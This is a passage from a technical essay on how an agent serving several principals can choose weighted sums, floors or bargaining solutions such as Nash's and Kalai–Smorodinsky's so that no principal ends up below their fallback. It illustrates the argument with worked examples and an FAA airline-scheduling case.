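| | May 13, 2005 (minutes of flight delay) | July 27, 2006 (minutes of flight delay) | May 13, 2005 (thousand minutes of passenger delay) | July 27, 2006 (thousand minutes of passenger delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 0 | 1,537.5 | 0 | 0 |
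| Airline 2 | 990 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline 3 | 990 | 1,800 | 269.7 | 244.8 |
| Airline 4 | 2,250 | 0 | 306 | 200.8 |
| Total | 4,230 | 3,337.5 | 575.7 | 445.6 |

Measured by flights, the best schedule for May 13 cut total delay by about 9 percent but did nothing for Airline 1. The best schedule for July 27 did nothing for Airlines 2 and 4. Other schedules would have helped every airline. On May 13, for example, the FAA could have cut each airline's delay by 967.5 minutes, for a total of 3,870.

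The passenger figures are a real example of a change of scale. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so counting passengers gave them more weight. On July 27 this eliminated Airline 1's reduction and gave Airline 4 a large one, where before it had none. Both measures are reasonable, and an airline would have good reason to argue about which one the FAA should use.

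No airline in the table does worse than under the old rule, because the model allows only utilities of zero or more. The case study therefore can't show how far below its fallback an airline would have fallen without that restriction. The exact zeros suggest that the restriction mattered, since it would be odd for an airline's gains and losses to cancel to the minute by chance in a schedule of thousands of flights.

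The FAA has since begun using software for this kind of coordination. In June 2026 it awarded an $875 million contract for SMART, a system that predicts congestion and proposes changes to schedules and routes before takeoff (Shepardson, *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS*, 2026). The main airline trade group welcomed it. But a few days before the September launch, airlines still did not know whether they could opt out, and they had worried that the system would lead to more cancellations and rescheduling (Raw Story, *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed*, 2026). The anxiety eased when officials promised limited use at first. Opting out matters because an airline that can't refuse a new schedule can't keep its fallback.

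By November the FAA was extending SMART to all 22 of its air traffic control centers. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes per flight. FAA specialists check its recommendations, and local controllers can reject them. Maximizing the total time saved would make this average look good, but we can't tell from the average whether any particular airline lost time.

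### When no breach can occur

The simplest guarantee, which the restriction in the 2012 model illustrates, is that every feasible outcome meets every floor. The outcome with the highest weighted sum then does too, whatever the weights. This condition would hold for Ana and Ben if their fallbacks were 3 and 2, because none of the three policies gives Ana less than 3 or Ben less than 2. It also holds for an agent that can only add to what its principals already have. Some theorists assume the condition. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) applies one of the standard bargaining axioms only to sets in which every option is individually rational, meaning that it leaves no one below their fallback.

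A weighted sum with positive weights leaves no principal below the fallback if every efficient outcome meets the floors. Suppose Ana's fallback is 3, Ben's is 2, and the agent gains a fourth policy worth 1 to each of them. This policy falls below both floors, but no positive weights select it because Q is better for both principals.

A breach is also impossible when the principals agree about what is best. If one policy is at least as good as every other for each principal, it has the highest weighted sum for any nonnegative weights. If the options include "do not use the agent", the agreed policy must also be at least as good as the fallback for everyone.

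A designer can create the first condition by removing the options that violate a floor before the agent maximizes the weighted sum. The weights then affect only the choice among the remaining options. The wealth management proposal takes a similar approach, maximizing a weighted sum of client and manager value subject to the requirement that each side does at least as well as with a reference service. For Ana and Ben, removing P and R leaves only Q, so the agent follows Q whatever the weights.

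Screening policies one at a time is stricter than floors on expected utility require. It removes P because P falls below Ben's floor, and R because R falls below Ana's. This also rules out a coin toss between P and R, which meets both floors in expectation.

Sometimes the agent cannot meet every floor. If Ana's fallback were 9 and Ben's were 6, every policy and every lottery would leave at least one of them worse off than without the agent, so no choice of weights would meet both floors.

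## Which weights keep every principal at or above the fallback?

Ana has a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and Ben has weight 1 − *a*. P scores 12*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + 10*a*, Q scores 5 + 3*a* and R scores 7 − 4*a*. Q beats P when *a* is below 3/7 and beats R when *a* is above 2/7. The agent therefore follows Q when *a* is between 2/7 and 3/7, and both principals are above their fallbacks of 4.

| Ana's weight | Policies with the highest weighted sum | Do they meet both floors? |
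|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | R | No, Ana gets 3 |
| 2/7 | R, Q and every lottery between them | Only if R's probability is at most 4/5 |
| Between 2/7 and 3/7 | Q | Yes |
| 3/7 | Q, P and every lottery between them | Only if P's probability is at most 1/3 |
| Above 3/7 | P | No, Ben gets 2 |

A weight is safe if at least one policy with the highest weighted sum meets every floor. Both 2/7 and 3/7 are safe, but an agent using either can still breach a floor, depending on how it breaks the tie. At 3/7, for example, an agent that tosses a fair coin between P and Q gives Ben an expected utility of 3.5, which is below his floor.

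Ben's weight must be between 4/3 and 5/2 times Ana's, so equal weights fall just outside the range. These limits are the rates at which Ana's utility trades against Ben's along the two efficient sides of the triangle, 4/3 between P and Q and 5/2 between Q and R.

### What moves the range

If Ana reports all her utilities, including her fallback, in numbers *k* times as large, the safe range runs from 2/(2 + 5*k*) to 3/(3 + 4*k*).

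| Ana's numbers | Lowest safe weight for Ana | Highest safe weight for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.444 | 0.600 |
| As first given | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Doubled | 0.167 | 0.273 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.038 | 0.070 |

No two of these ranges overlap, so a designer who fully knows Ana's preferences but doesn't know her units to within a factor of two can't pick a weight that is sure to be safe. Equal weights are safe if she halves her numbers, but only because of the units. Even when the weights are very lopsided, the principal with the larger weight may not be the one whose gains count more. If the client in the earlier example with mismatched euro scales had 95 percent of the weight, one euro for the firm would still count as much as about 53 for the client, by a formula in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*.

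Changing Ben's fallback, by contrast, doesn't affect the safe range as long as the fallback stays above 2 and no higher than 5, because Q meets his floor and P doesn't. If his fallback is above 5 but no higher than 6.6, the only safe weight for Ana is 2/7. For example, when his fallback is 5.5, any higher weight for Ana gives Ben at most 5, and any lower weight leads to R, which gives Ana 3, less than her fallback. At 2/7 the agent can choose between Q and R by lottery, and the lottery meets both floors if R's probability is between 1/4 and 4/5. Neither Q nor R meets both floors alone, so the agent needs the lottery as well as the right weight. If Ben's fallback is above 6.6, no weights are safe, because no lottery meets both floors.

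The range collapses suddenly because the triangle's sides are straight, whereas on a curved edge it shrinks gradually. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that when Ana gains *g* over her fallback, Ben can gain at most 3 − *g*²/8 over his. At that point on the edge, a small further gain for Ana reduces Ben's gain by *g*/4 times as much, so the agent stops there if Ana's weight is *g*/4 times Ben's. Ben is at his fallback when *g* is about 4.9, so Ana's weight can be up to 1.22 times his, and equal weights are safe. If Ben's fallback then rises by 1, the limit falls to exactly 1, and equal weights leave him just at his fallback. If it rises by 2 instead, the limit falls to 0.71, and equal weights leave him below it.

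### Why safe weights exist

Safe weights exist whenever the feasible set is convex and compact and contains at least one individually rational point. (A compact set is bounded and includes its own edge. Finitely many policies and the lotteries over them always produce one.)

To prove this, note that the feasible outcomes that meet every floor form a nonempty compact set, so one of them, *u*, has the largest unweighted sum of utilities. Suppose some feasible outcome were better than *u* for one principal and no worse for the others. That outcome would also meet every floor and have a larger sum, which contradicts the choice of *u*. So *u* is Pareto-efficient in the whole feasible set, including the part below the floors. Because the set is convex, the separating line from the polytope lemma gives nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which no feasible outcome scores more than *u*. Those weights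 are safe because *u* maximizes the weighted sum and meets every floor.

For Ana and Ben, *u* is (9.33, 4) and the proof gives Ana a weight of 3/7. The argument works for any number of principals and would also work with any positively weighted sum in place of the plain one.

This is compatible with the earlier result that no fixed weights are safe in every situation, because the designer now chooses the weights after seeing the options and fallbacks. But the theorem has limited practical use, because the designer must already know an acceptable outcome to work backwards from it to the weights.

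With finitely many policies, all the weights can be positive. In other convex sets, the only safe weights may include a zero, and then they offer little protection. We can show this by adding fallbacks to an economy that Che and colleagues describe. It has one unit each of two goods, say wine and bread. The first person's utility is the amount of wine she gets. The second person's utility is his bread plus the square root of his wine. Suppose she starts with all the wine and he starts with all the bread, so each has a fallback utility of 1. Then the only outcome that leaves neither worse off is for both to keep what they have.

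If the second person has any positive weight, the agent takes a little wine from the first, because the first drops raise his utility far more than losing them lowers hers. His weight therefore has to be zero. But then the agent has no reason to leave him his bread and may throw it away. Che and colleagues deal with such cases by maximizing in rounds. The agent first maximizes the first person's utility, and then, among the outcomes that tie, maximizes a sum in which both people have positive weight, so the second person keeps his bread. They prove that every efficient point of a closed convex set remains after some finite series of such rounds.

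### Maximizing the sum subject to floors

A designer can instead keep the weights and add the floors as constraints. With equal weights, the agent then maximizes Ana's utility plus Ben's among the lotteries that give each of them at least 4.

Without floors the agent follows P, but with them it has to move toward Q until Ben expects 4. If it follows P with probability *p* and Q otherwise, Ana expects 8 + 4*p*, Ben expects 5 − 3*p*, and the total is 13 + *p*. The total rises with *p*, but Ben's floor limits *p* to 1/3. The agent therefore does best by following P one third of the time and Q two thirds of the time, which gives Ana 9.33 and Ben 4, for a total of 13.33.

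The Lagrangian is a standard tool for problems of this kind. It replaces each constraint with a price for falling short and a matching reward for exceeding the requirement. Write *x* for Ana's expected utility and *y* for Ben's, and let *λ* and *μ* be two prices, or multipliers, that are zero or positive. The Lagrangian is

*L* = *x* + *y* + *λ*(*x* − 4) + *μ*(*y* − 4).

Collecting terms gives

*L* = (1 + *λ*)*x* + (1 + *μ*)*y* − 4(*λ* + *μ*).

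The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. An agent that maximizes *L* therefore maximizes a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is 1 plus the multiplier on their floor, which is 1 + *λ* for Ana and 1 + *μ* for Ben.

For any outcome that meets both floors, the added terms are zero or positive, so *L* is at least as large as the plain total. The highest value of *L* over all policies is therefore an upper limit on the total the agent can reach within the floors. Different multipliers give different limits, and the right multipliers are those that give the lowest limit, which is the most informative. Ana's floor has no effect at (9.33, 4), where she is far above it, so her multiplier is zero and the table varies only Ben's.

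| Ben's multiplier *μ* | *L* for P | *L* for Q | *L* for R | Highest *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| 1/3 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 11 | 13.33 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

The lowest limit is 13.33, at a multiplier of 1/3. The lottery reaches that total, so no other policy that meets the floors can have a higher one. The effective weights are 1 for Ana and 4/3 for Ben. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 3/7 and 4/7, so Ana's weight is at the upper end of the safe range.

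### The shadow price of Ben's floor

The multiplier of 1/3 is also the shadow price of Ben's floor, which is how much the weighted sum falls per unit increase in the floor, for small increases. If the floor rises from 4 to 4.1, the probability of P has to fall from 1/3 to 0.3. The outcome becomes (9.2, 4.1), and the weighted sum drops from 13.33 to 13.3. Ana loses 4/3 of a unit for each unit Ben gains, so the net loss is 1/3 per unit.

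The trade-off rate stays constant only while the agent moves along the same side of the triangle. With Ana's floor at 4 and equal starting weights, the rate depends on Ben's floor as follows.

| Ben's floor | What the agent does | Shadow price | Effective weights, Ana to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Follows P | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Between 2 and 5 | Mixes P and Q | 1/3 | 3 to 4 |
| Between 5 and 6.6 | Mixes Q and R | 3/2 | 2 to 5 |

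When the floor is exactly 5, the agent follows Q. Raising the floor slightly reduces the optimal value by 3/2 per unit, while lowering it slightly increases the optimal value by only 1/3 per unit. Any multiplier from 1/3 to 3/2 therefore supports Q, and the corresponding weights for Ana range from 2/7 to 3/7.

A suitable multiplier exists in general because lotteries make the best total a concave function of the floor. Let *V*(*f*) be the highest total available when Ben's floor is *f*, leaving out Ana's floor because it has no effect here. A coin toss between the best policies for two floors gives Ben at least the average of the two floors, and its total is the average of the two totals. The graph of *V* therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. At *f* = 4, some straight line touches the graph and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let *μ* be the rate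 at which that line falls.

Any feasible outcome (*x*, *y*) has a total of at most *V*(*y*), which is at most *V*(4) − *μ*(*y* − 4). Its Lagrangian, *x* + *y* + *μ*(*y* − 4), is therefore at most *V*(4). So no feasible outcome, whether or not it meets Ben's floor, has a higher Lagrangian than the best outcome that meets it.

The argument fails if the touching line is vertical, as in the example with wine and bread. Lowering the wine owner's floor slightly raises the total at an unlimited rate, so no finite multiplier is high enough. Theorists usually rule this out by assuming that some available policy puts everyone strictly above their floors. This assumption isn't needed when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies and any lottery over them.

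### Floors as a correction to the weights

If the designer instead gives Ana twice Ben's weight, the agent follows P without floors. With floors, it uses the same lottery as before, one third P and two thirds Q. Ben's multiplier is now 5/3, which brings the effective weights to 2 for Ana and 8/3 for Ben, again a ratio of 3 to 4. Any starting weight for Ana above 3/7 of the total leads to this lottery, so two designers who want to give her 45 percent and 95 percent of the weight will get the same result if they agree on the floors.

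Suppose instead that Ben has three times Ana's weight. Without floors, the agent would follow R. With them, Ana's floor binds, and the agent mixes one fifth Q with four fifths R, which gives (4, 6.6). Ana's multiplier is 1/5, so the effective weights are 1.2 and 3, a ratio of 2 to 5. When the starting weights are inside the safe range, both multipliers are zero and the agent follows Q. The floors therefore change only weights outside the range, replacing them with the nearest end of it.

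Economists have found the same rule in arrangements that people can leave. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) models two village households that help each other through bad years. Either household can stop cooperating at any time, so each must expect to do at least as well by staying as by leaving and bearing any penalty. Each combination of incomes has a range of acceptable ratios between the households' marginal utilities (the value to each of a little more consumption). This ratio corresponds to the ratio of weights. If last year's ratio is still acceptable, the households keep it. Otherwise they move to the nearest end of this year's range, where one of them is indifferent between staying and leaving.

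Ligon and colleagues tested the model on data from three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than a model in which households share all risk and never adjust the ratio, though wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. This is decent evidence that such floors shape real agreements, but it doesn't show whether an agent's principals would accept the same rule. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) extends the underlying mathematics to a broad class of problems with commitments over time, in which past multipliers serve as weights in later decisions.

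### Why the weights don't specify the lottery

Choosing safe weights and imposing floors lead to the same outcomes, apart from ties. If the weights are safe, some policy that meets every floor has the highest weighted sum of all policies, so the floors can be added without lowering the maximum sum. Conversely, if finite multipliers exist, the best policy under the floors has the highest weighted sum for the effective weights, so those weights are safe.

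With weights of 3 and 4, P and Q tie, so the agent may still follow P and leave Ben with 2. The weights don't determine the probability of one third, because they are the same for every floor of Ben's between 2 and 5. The lottery that just meets the floor changes with it, from almost certainly P when the floor is near 2 to almost certainly Q when it is near 5.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which studies a machine that serves two parties, lists flat sides of the efficient edge among the obstacles to using its results in negotiations. A pair of weights can select a whole flat side, and part of that side may leave a party worse off than its best alternative to an agreement. Flat sides are common, and Marimon and Werner (2021) trace them to linear preferences, feasible sets that are not convex, and the lotteries that economists use to make such sets convex. The lotteries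 that guarantee safe weights can therefore also create flat sides.

In an extreme case, every policy ties on the weighted sum. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to watch two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region for any number of steps, but it can't stay at the base for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the problem, with the agent spending a third of its time in each place.

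If a weighted sum of the time spent in each place replaces the requirements and the base has the highest weight, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one region has the highest weight, the agent never leaves it. The right policy has the highest sum only when all three weights are equal, when every other policy ties with it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with the right multipliers, the best policies under the requirements always have the highest weighted sum, but other policies may have it too. They also point out that a weighted sum always has a best policy that doesn't use chance, while requirements often call for one that does. Training methods that adjust the multipliers step by step have the same problem.

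A designer can avoid the tie between P and Q by giving Ana a weight strictly inside the safe range, such as 0.4. The agent then follows Q, which meets both floors but totals 13 instead of 13.33. This doesn't work when Ben's fallback is 5.5, because the only safe weight is then 2/7, where Q and R tie. Maximizing in rounds doesn't help either, because a lottery between two policies can have the highest sum in a later round only if the two policies tie in that round too.

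*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the edge curves and each point on it has its own weights. This works, but the weights have to be very precise. Suppose we subtract *p*²/100 from each principal's utility, where *p* is the probability of P. A weight of about 0.4295 for Ana makes the agent follow P one third of the time, while a weight of 0.4315 makes it follow P every time. A smaller adjustment would leave even less margin for error.

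The simplest solution is to write the lottery into the policy. In Critch and Russell's setup, the principals agree on a policy before the agent starts, so they can specify the probabilities of one third and two thirds directly. We can then use the weights to explain why the lottery is efficient, but the agent doesn't need them to carry it out.

### When lotteries are not available

The existence proof requires convexity, so without lotteries there may be no weights that keep every principal at or above the floor. The wealth management proposal gives an example with three options, worth (1, 1/4), (1/4, 1) and (3/5, 3/5) to two principals. Suppose each has a floor of 1/2. Only the compromise, (3/5, 3/5), meets both floors, but for any choice of weights, one of the other two options has a higher weighted sum.

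No weights select the option that gives each principal 3/5. Its weighted sum is 3/5 for any weights that add up to 1. If the first principal's weight is *a*, the option that favors her scores 1/4 + 3*a*/4 and the option that favors the other principal scores 1 − 3*a*/4. These two scores average 5/8, so at least one is 5/8 or more, which exceeds 3/5. Multipliers don't help, because they only change the weights. With equal starting weights, the lowest upper bound the Lagrangian gives is 1.25, while the best acceptable option totals 1.2.

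Allowing lotteries makes safe weights possible again. A fair lottery between the two lopsided options gives each principal an expected 5/8, which is above the floor and better than the compromise. Only equal weights are safe, and they make the two lopsided options tie, so the agent still needs an instruction to randomize, choosing each with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

But whatever the lottery's result, one principal ends up with 1/4, half the floor that the lottery meets in expectation. Principals who can absorb a bad result, or who expect many such decisions to even out, may reasonably prefer the lottery. A principal who faces the decision once and can't tolerate ending up with 1/4 has good reason to insist on the compromise. In that case, the designer has to require at least 1/2 for each principal in every outcome, because no choice of weights will guarantee it.

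## Why do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always respect the fallbacks?

Bargaining theorists start from the fallbacks instead of from weights. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate in several ways and asked how much each should expect to get. His answer, the Nash solution, is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. If Ana gets *x* and Ben gets *y*, the agent maximizes

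(*x* − 4)(*y* − 4)

over the feasible outcomes in which *x* and *y* are both at least 4.

At Q, Ana gains 4 and Ben gains 1, so the product is 4. If the agent follows R with probability *r* and Q otherwise, Ana gains 4 − 5*r* and Ben gains 1 + 2*r*. The product is then 4 + 3*r* − 10*r*², which is highest at *r* = 0.15. Mixing Q with P instead lowers the product. The agent therefore follows Q 85 percent of the time and R 15 percent of the time. This gives (7.25, 5.3), with gains of 3.25 and 1.3 and a product of 4.225.

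### Why nobody ends up below the fallback

The floors hold because the agent compares only outcomes that meet them. Without that restriction, the Nash product could favor an outcome that harms both principals, because the product of two losses is positive. Suppose the agent could follow a fourth policy worth 1 to each principal. Ana and Ben would each end up 3 below their fallbacks, and the product would be 9, more than twice the product at the Nash solution. With three principals, an unrestricted agent could also harm two of them to benefit the third.

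Textbooks can treat the restriction briefly because bargainers can refuse proposals. *Barganing solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, leaves out every proposal that gives someone less than their fallback because that person would reject it. Nash likewise assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. When an agent acts without asking its principals, they have no chance to refuse, so its designer has to write the restriction into the objective.

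The product rule makes everyone strictly better off than the fallback whenever that is feasible. An outcome that does so has a positive product of gains, while any outcome that leaves someone exactly at the fallback has a product of zero. By contrast, maximizing the plain sum subject to floors leaves Ben exactly at his fallback of 4.

If no outcome benefits everyone, all the products are zero and the formula doesn't single out an outcome. For example, if the agent's only useful option gave Ana 2 extra units and left Ben at his fallback, that option would tie with doing nothing. Nash set such cases aside. The floors still hold, but the designer needs another rule to break the tie.

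### Nash's axioms

Nash derived the formula from four conditions, or axioms, on how the outcome should depend on the options and fallbacks:

- **Efficiency.** The outcome is Pareto-efficient.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two people's gains leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or unit of someone's utility scale doesn't change what the agent does.
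- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the chosen outcome remains available, the agent still chooses it.

None of these axioms mentions floors. Yet Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies all four whenever both people can gain. (From here on, "do not use the agent" counts as an option alongside P, Q and R, which doesn't change the solution.)

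The first step of the proof uses scale invariance to measure Ana's gains in units of 3.25 and Ben's in units of 1.3, so that the Nash solution becomes (1, 1). Q becomes about (1.23, 0.77), R becomes (−0.31, 2.31) and P becomes (2.46, −1.54). The two rescaled gains add up to 2 at the Nash solution, Q and R, and to less than 2 at P.

No feasible outcome totals more than 2 on these scales. If one did, the agent could choose it with a small probability and otherwise keep (1, 1), and the product would rise above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest product available.

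We can add imaginary outcomes to the real ones to form a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. Symmetry and efficiency require the agent to choose (1, 1) from this set. Removing the imaginary outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence the agent chooses it from the real set too.

Nash's own example shows how this differs from maximizing a sum. Bill and Jack can barter but have no money.

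| | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Without a trade, Bill's goods are worth 12 to Bill and Jack's goods are worth 6 to Jack. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets the pen, toy and knife in return. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

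An agent that maximized the plain sum would give each item to whoever values it more. Jack would be sure of getting only the book, because he and Bill value the whip, bat and hat equally. If Bill got all three, Jack would end up with 4, which is less than his fallback of 6. If Bill doubled his numbers, the Nash solution would stay the same, but an agent maximizing the sum would give Jack the book at most, so he would certainly fall below his fallback.

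### The weights behind the product

Nash's proof also gives the weights his solution implies. On the rescaled axes, the Nash solution has the highest plain sum of all feasible outcomes, including those below the floors. Dividing Ana's gain by 3.25 is the same as giving her a weight of 1/3.25. The Nash solution therefore maximizes a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is inversely proportional to their gain over the fallback at that solution.

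For Ana and Ben, 1/3.25 and 1/1.3 are in the ratio 2 to 5, so the weights are 2/7 and 5/7. Ana's weight is at the lower end of the safe range. With these weights, Q and R tie, so the designer still needs the product to find the probability of 15 percent.

A principal's weight grows as they get closer to their floor. Suppose the agent follows P 30 percent of the time and Q otherwise, so that Ana gains 5.2 and Ben gains 0.1. Under the product rule, a small additional gain for Ben then counts 52 times as much as an equal gain for Ana. Ana loses only 4/3 of a unit for each unit Ben gains as the agent moves toward Q, so it moves to Q. There, Ben's gains still count four times as much as Ana's, and she loses 5/2 units for each unit he gains as the agent moves toward R. The agent therefore keeps moving toward R until Ben's gains count only 5/2 times as much as Ana's.

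Raising Ben's fallback also raises his weight, at least at first.

| Ben's fallback | Probability of R | Outcome | Ben's weight as a multiple of Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (8, 5) | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0 | (8, 5) | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | (7.25, 5.3) | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.40 | (6, 5.8) | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.65 | (4.75, 6.3) | 2.5 |

In all these cases the agent follows Q when it doesn't follow R. Ben's relative weight stops at 2.5 because the side from Q to R is straight. On a curved edge, his weight keeps rising as his fallback rises. In the earlier example where Ben can gain at most 3 − *g*²/8 when Ana gains *g*, his weight is 1.41 times hers. It increases to 1.73 times if his fallback rises by 1, and to 2.45 times if it rises by 2. Some critics call such rules inconsistent because the weights depend on the options and fallbacks.

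The weights also guarantee each principal a gain well above the floor. Ben's largest possible gain, while Ana's floor holds, is 2.6. On the rescaled axes, the two gains in that outcome total at most 2, and Ana's isn't negative. So 2.6 divided by Ben's gain in the Nash solution is at most 2, which means the Nash solution gives him at least 1.3, and in this case it gives him exactly 1.3. By the same reasoning, each of *n* principals gets at least 1/*n* of their largest possible gain.

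### Roth's theorem

Neither efficiency nor the floors imply the other, but Roth proved that a strict version of the floors can replace efficiency in Nash's list of axioms. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and independence and always leaves every principal strictly above the fallback.

The proof shows that such a rule can't waste anything:

1. The rule never chooses an outcome below a floor, so by independence we can ignore those outcomes.
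2. Add every wasteful outcome, meaning any pair of nonnegative gains that some available outcome matches or beats for both principals. This doesn't change which outcomes are efficient.
3. Suppose the rule chooses an inefficient outcome from this larger set, for instance gains of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Q gives them 4 and 1.
4. Halve all of Ana's gains. Every outcome in the shrunken set was already in the larger one, because wasteful outcomes are available. Q now gives (2, 1), so the rule's earlier choice is still available, and by independence the rule chooses it again.
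5. But halving Ana's gains only changes her units. By scale invariance, the rule's choice should have changed from (2, 1) to (1, 1), which is a contradiction.

The rule must therefore choose an efficient outcome from the larger set. That outcome was also in the original set, so by independence the rule chooses it there too. All four of Nash's axioms now hold, and his theorem completes the proof. Roth notes that the result doesn't depend on there being two people.

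The fifth step needs strictly positive gains, since halving a gain of zero leaves it at zero. A rule that always returns the fallback therefore meets every other condition. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) describes a later result by Roth that if principals may end up exactly at their fallbacks, this rule and the Nash solution are the only two rules that do so.

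Maximizing the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities subject to floors is also efficient, so Roth's theorem doesn't make the Nash solution the only sensible way to respect floors. But changing the units of either utility can change which outcome maximizes the sum, so the case for the Nash solution depends heavily on scale invariance. That axiom is doubtful as a description of how people bargain. *Truncated Leximin solutions* (Driesen, 2016) cites an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which subjects compared their utilities with each other's. The axiom is easier to defend for an agent whose principals report their preferences on arbitrary scales, because without it a principal could change the outcome just by changing units.

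### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Critics object that a person's best possible result affects what they can reasonably demand, even if nobody expects them to get it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave a different set of axioms for two people that lead to a rule Howard Raiffa had proposed in 1953.

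The rule starts with the largest gain each principal could get without putting the other below their floor. Ana's is 5.33, at (9.33, 4), and Ben's is 2.6, at (4, 6.6). Combining their best results gives (9.33, 6.6), called the ideal point, which is not feasible here. The agent draws a straight line from the fallback (4, 4) to the ideal point and chooses the last feasible outcome on it.

That outcome is about (6.93, 5.43). The agent follows Q about 79 percent of the time and R about 21 percent, and each principal gets about 55 percent of their largest possible gain. With two principals, this share can't be less than half, because a coin toss between their best results gives each at least half.

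Neither principal can lose, even if the ideal point changes, because the line starts at the fallbacks and rises for both. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that ignores the floors when working out each person's best result. Ana's largest gain is then 8, at P, and Ben's is 3, at R. The line is flatter and leads to about (7.35, 5.26), which still meets both floors. The drawback is that P strengthens Ana's claim even though Ben would never agree to P.

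Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, new options must not make a principal worse off if the other principal's best possible result stays the same.

Under the Nash solution, a principal can end up with less when the agent becomes able to do more, even if neither principal's largest possible gain changes. Suppose the agent can give either of two principals 100 percent of their largest gain and the other nothing, or give both 75 percent. The Nash solution gives each 75 percent. Then an upgrade lets the agent give the first principal 100 percent and the second 70 percent. The Nash solution switches to this option because it raises the product of the two gains from 0.5625 to 0.7, so the second principal gets less than before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give both about 77 percent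 after the upgrade. The second principal's loss under the Nash solution is still much smaller than Ben's when P became available under equal weights, because the product rule never takes anyone below their fallback.

If we measure each gain as a fraction of the principal's largest gain, the ideal point is (1, 1), and the proposed solution gives both principals the same fraction *z*. In the smaller, symmetric set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*z*, *z*), symmetry and efficiency require the solution (*z*, *z*). The real set has the same ideal point and, if people can throw utility away, contains this smaller set. By monotonicity, both principals must then get at least *z* in the real set. No feasible outcome gives either of them more without giving the other less, so both get exactly *z*, and the axioms lead to the line.

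The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up independence to get monotonicity. If P were removed, Ana's largest gain would fall from 5.33 to 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move to about (6.48, 5.61). Ana would lose almost half a unit, even though the agent never followed P. The Nash solution would stay at (7.25, 5.3).

### Gains and sacrifices

Nalebuff compares the two solutions with a third, the relative utilitarian solution, which scales each person's utility so that their fallback is 0 and their largest gain is 1, then maximizes the unweighted sum. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe gets no benefit from more than two-thirds. If they don't agree, neither gets any.

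| | Ana's and Ben's utilities | Abe's share of his largest gain | Bea's share of hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | (8, 5) | 100% | 33% |
| Nash | (7.25, 5.3) | 75% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.93, 5.43) | 60% | 60% |

The Nash solution always lies between the other two or matches one of them. It gives Abe and Bea half the serving each, just as it would if Abe wanted all of it. Nalebuff finds this unsettling, because Abe in effect gets credit for giving up broccoli he didn't want.

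Nalebuff's main complaint is that Nash's axioms give a different answer if people measure how much each gives up from their best result instead of how much each gains. The axioms give Bea two-thirds of the serving when applied to sacrifices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same either way, because two people who each get 60 percent of their largest gain also each give up 40 percent. The choice can matter in practice. Nalebuff describes negotiating over $5 million in savings with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. The larger company wanted 80 percent because money meant less to it, so it needed more to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that the larger company could therefore give up 80 percent more easily.

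Either perspective is compatible with the floors, since Nalebuff excludes outcomes below the fallback. With two principals, the relative utilitarian weights would respect the floors even without that exclusion. Suppose some policy left Ben below his fallback and had a higher total than any outcome that meets both floors. Ben's best result totals at least 1, so this policy would total more than 1. A lottery between this policy and Ben's best result could leave Ben exactly at his fallback and would also total more than 1. Ana would receive that entire total, which is impossible because it exceeds her largest possible gain.

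The argument fails with three principals. Suppose the agent can do nothing, give any one of them a gain of 1 and the others nothing, or follow a policy worth (1, 1, −1/2). That policy totals 1.5, while no lottery that meets all the floors totals more than 4/3. An agent using the relative utilitarian weights therefore chooses that policy and leaves the third principal below the fallback, unless the designer adds the floors separately.

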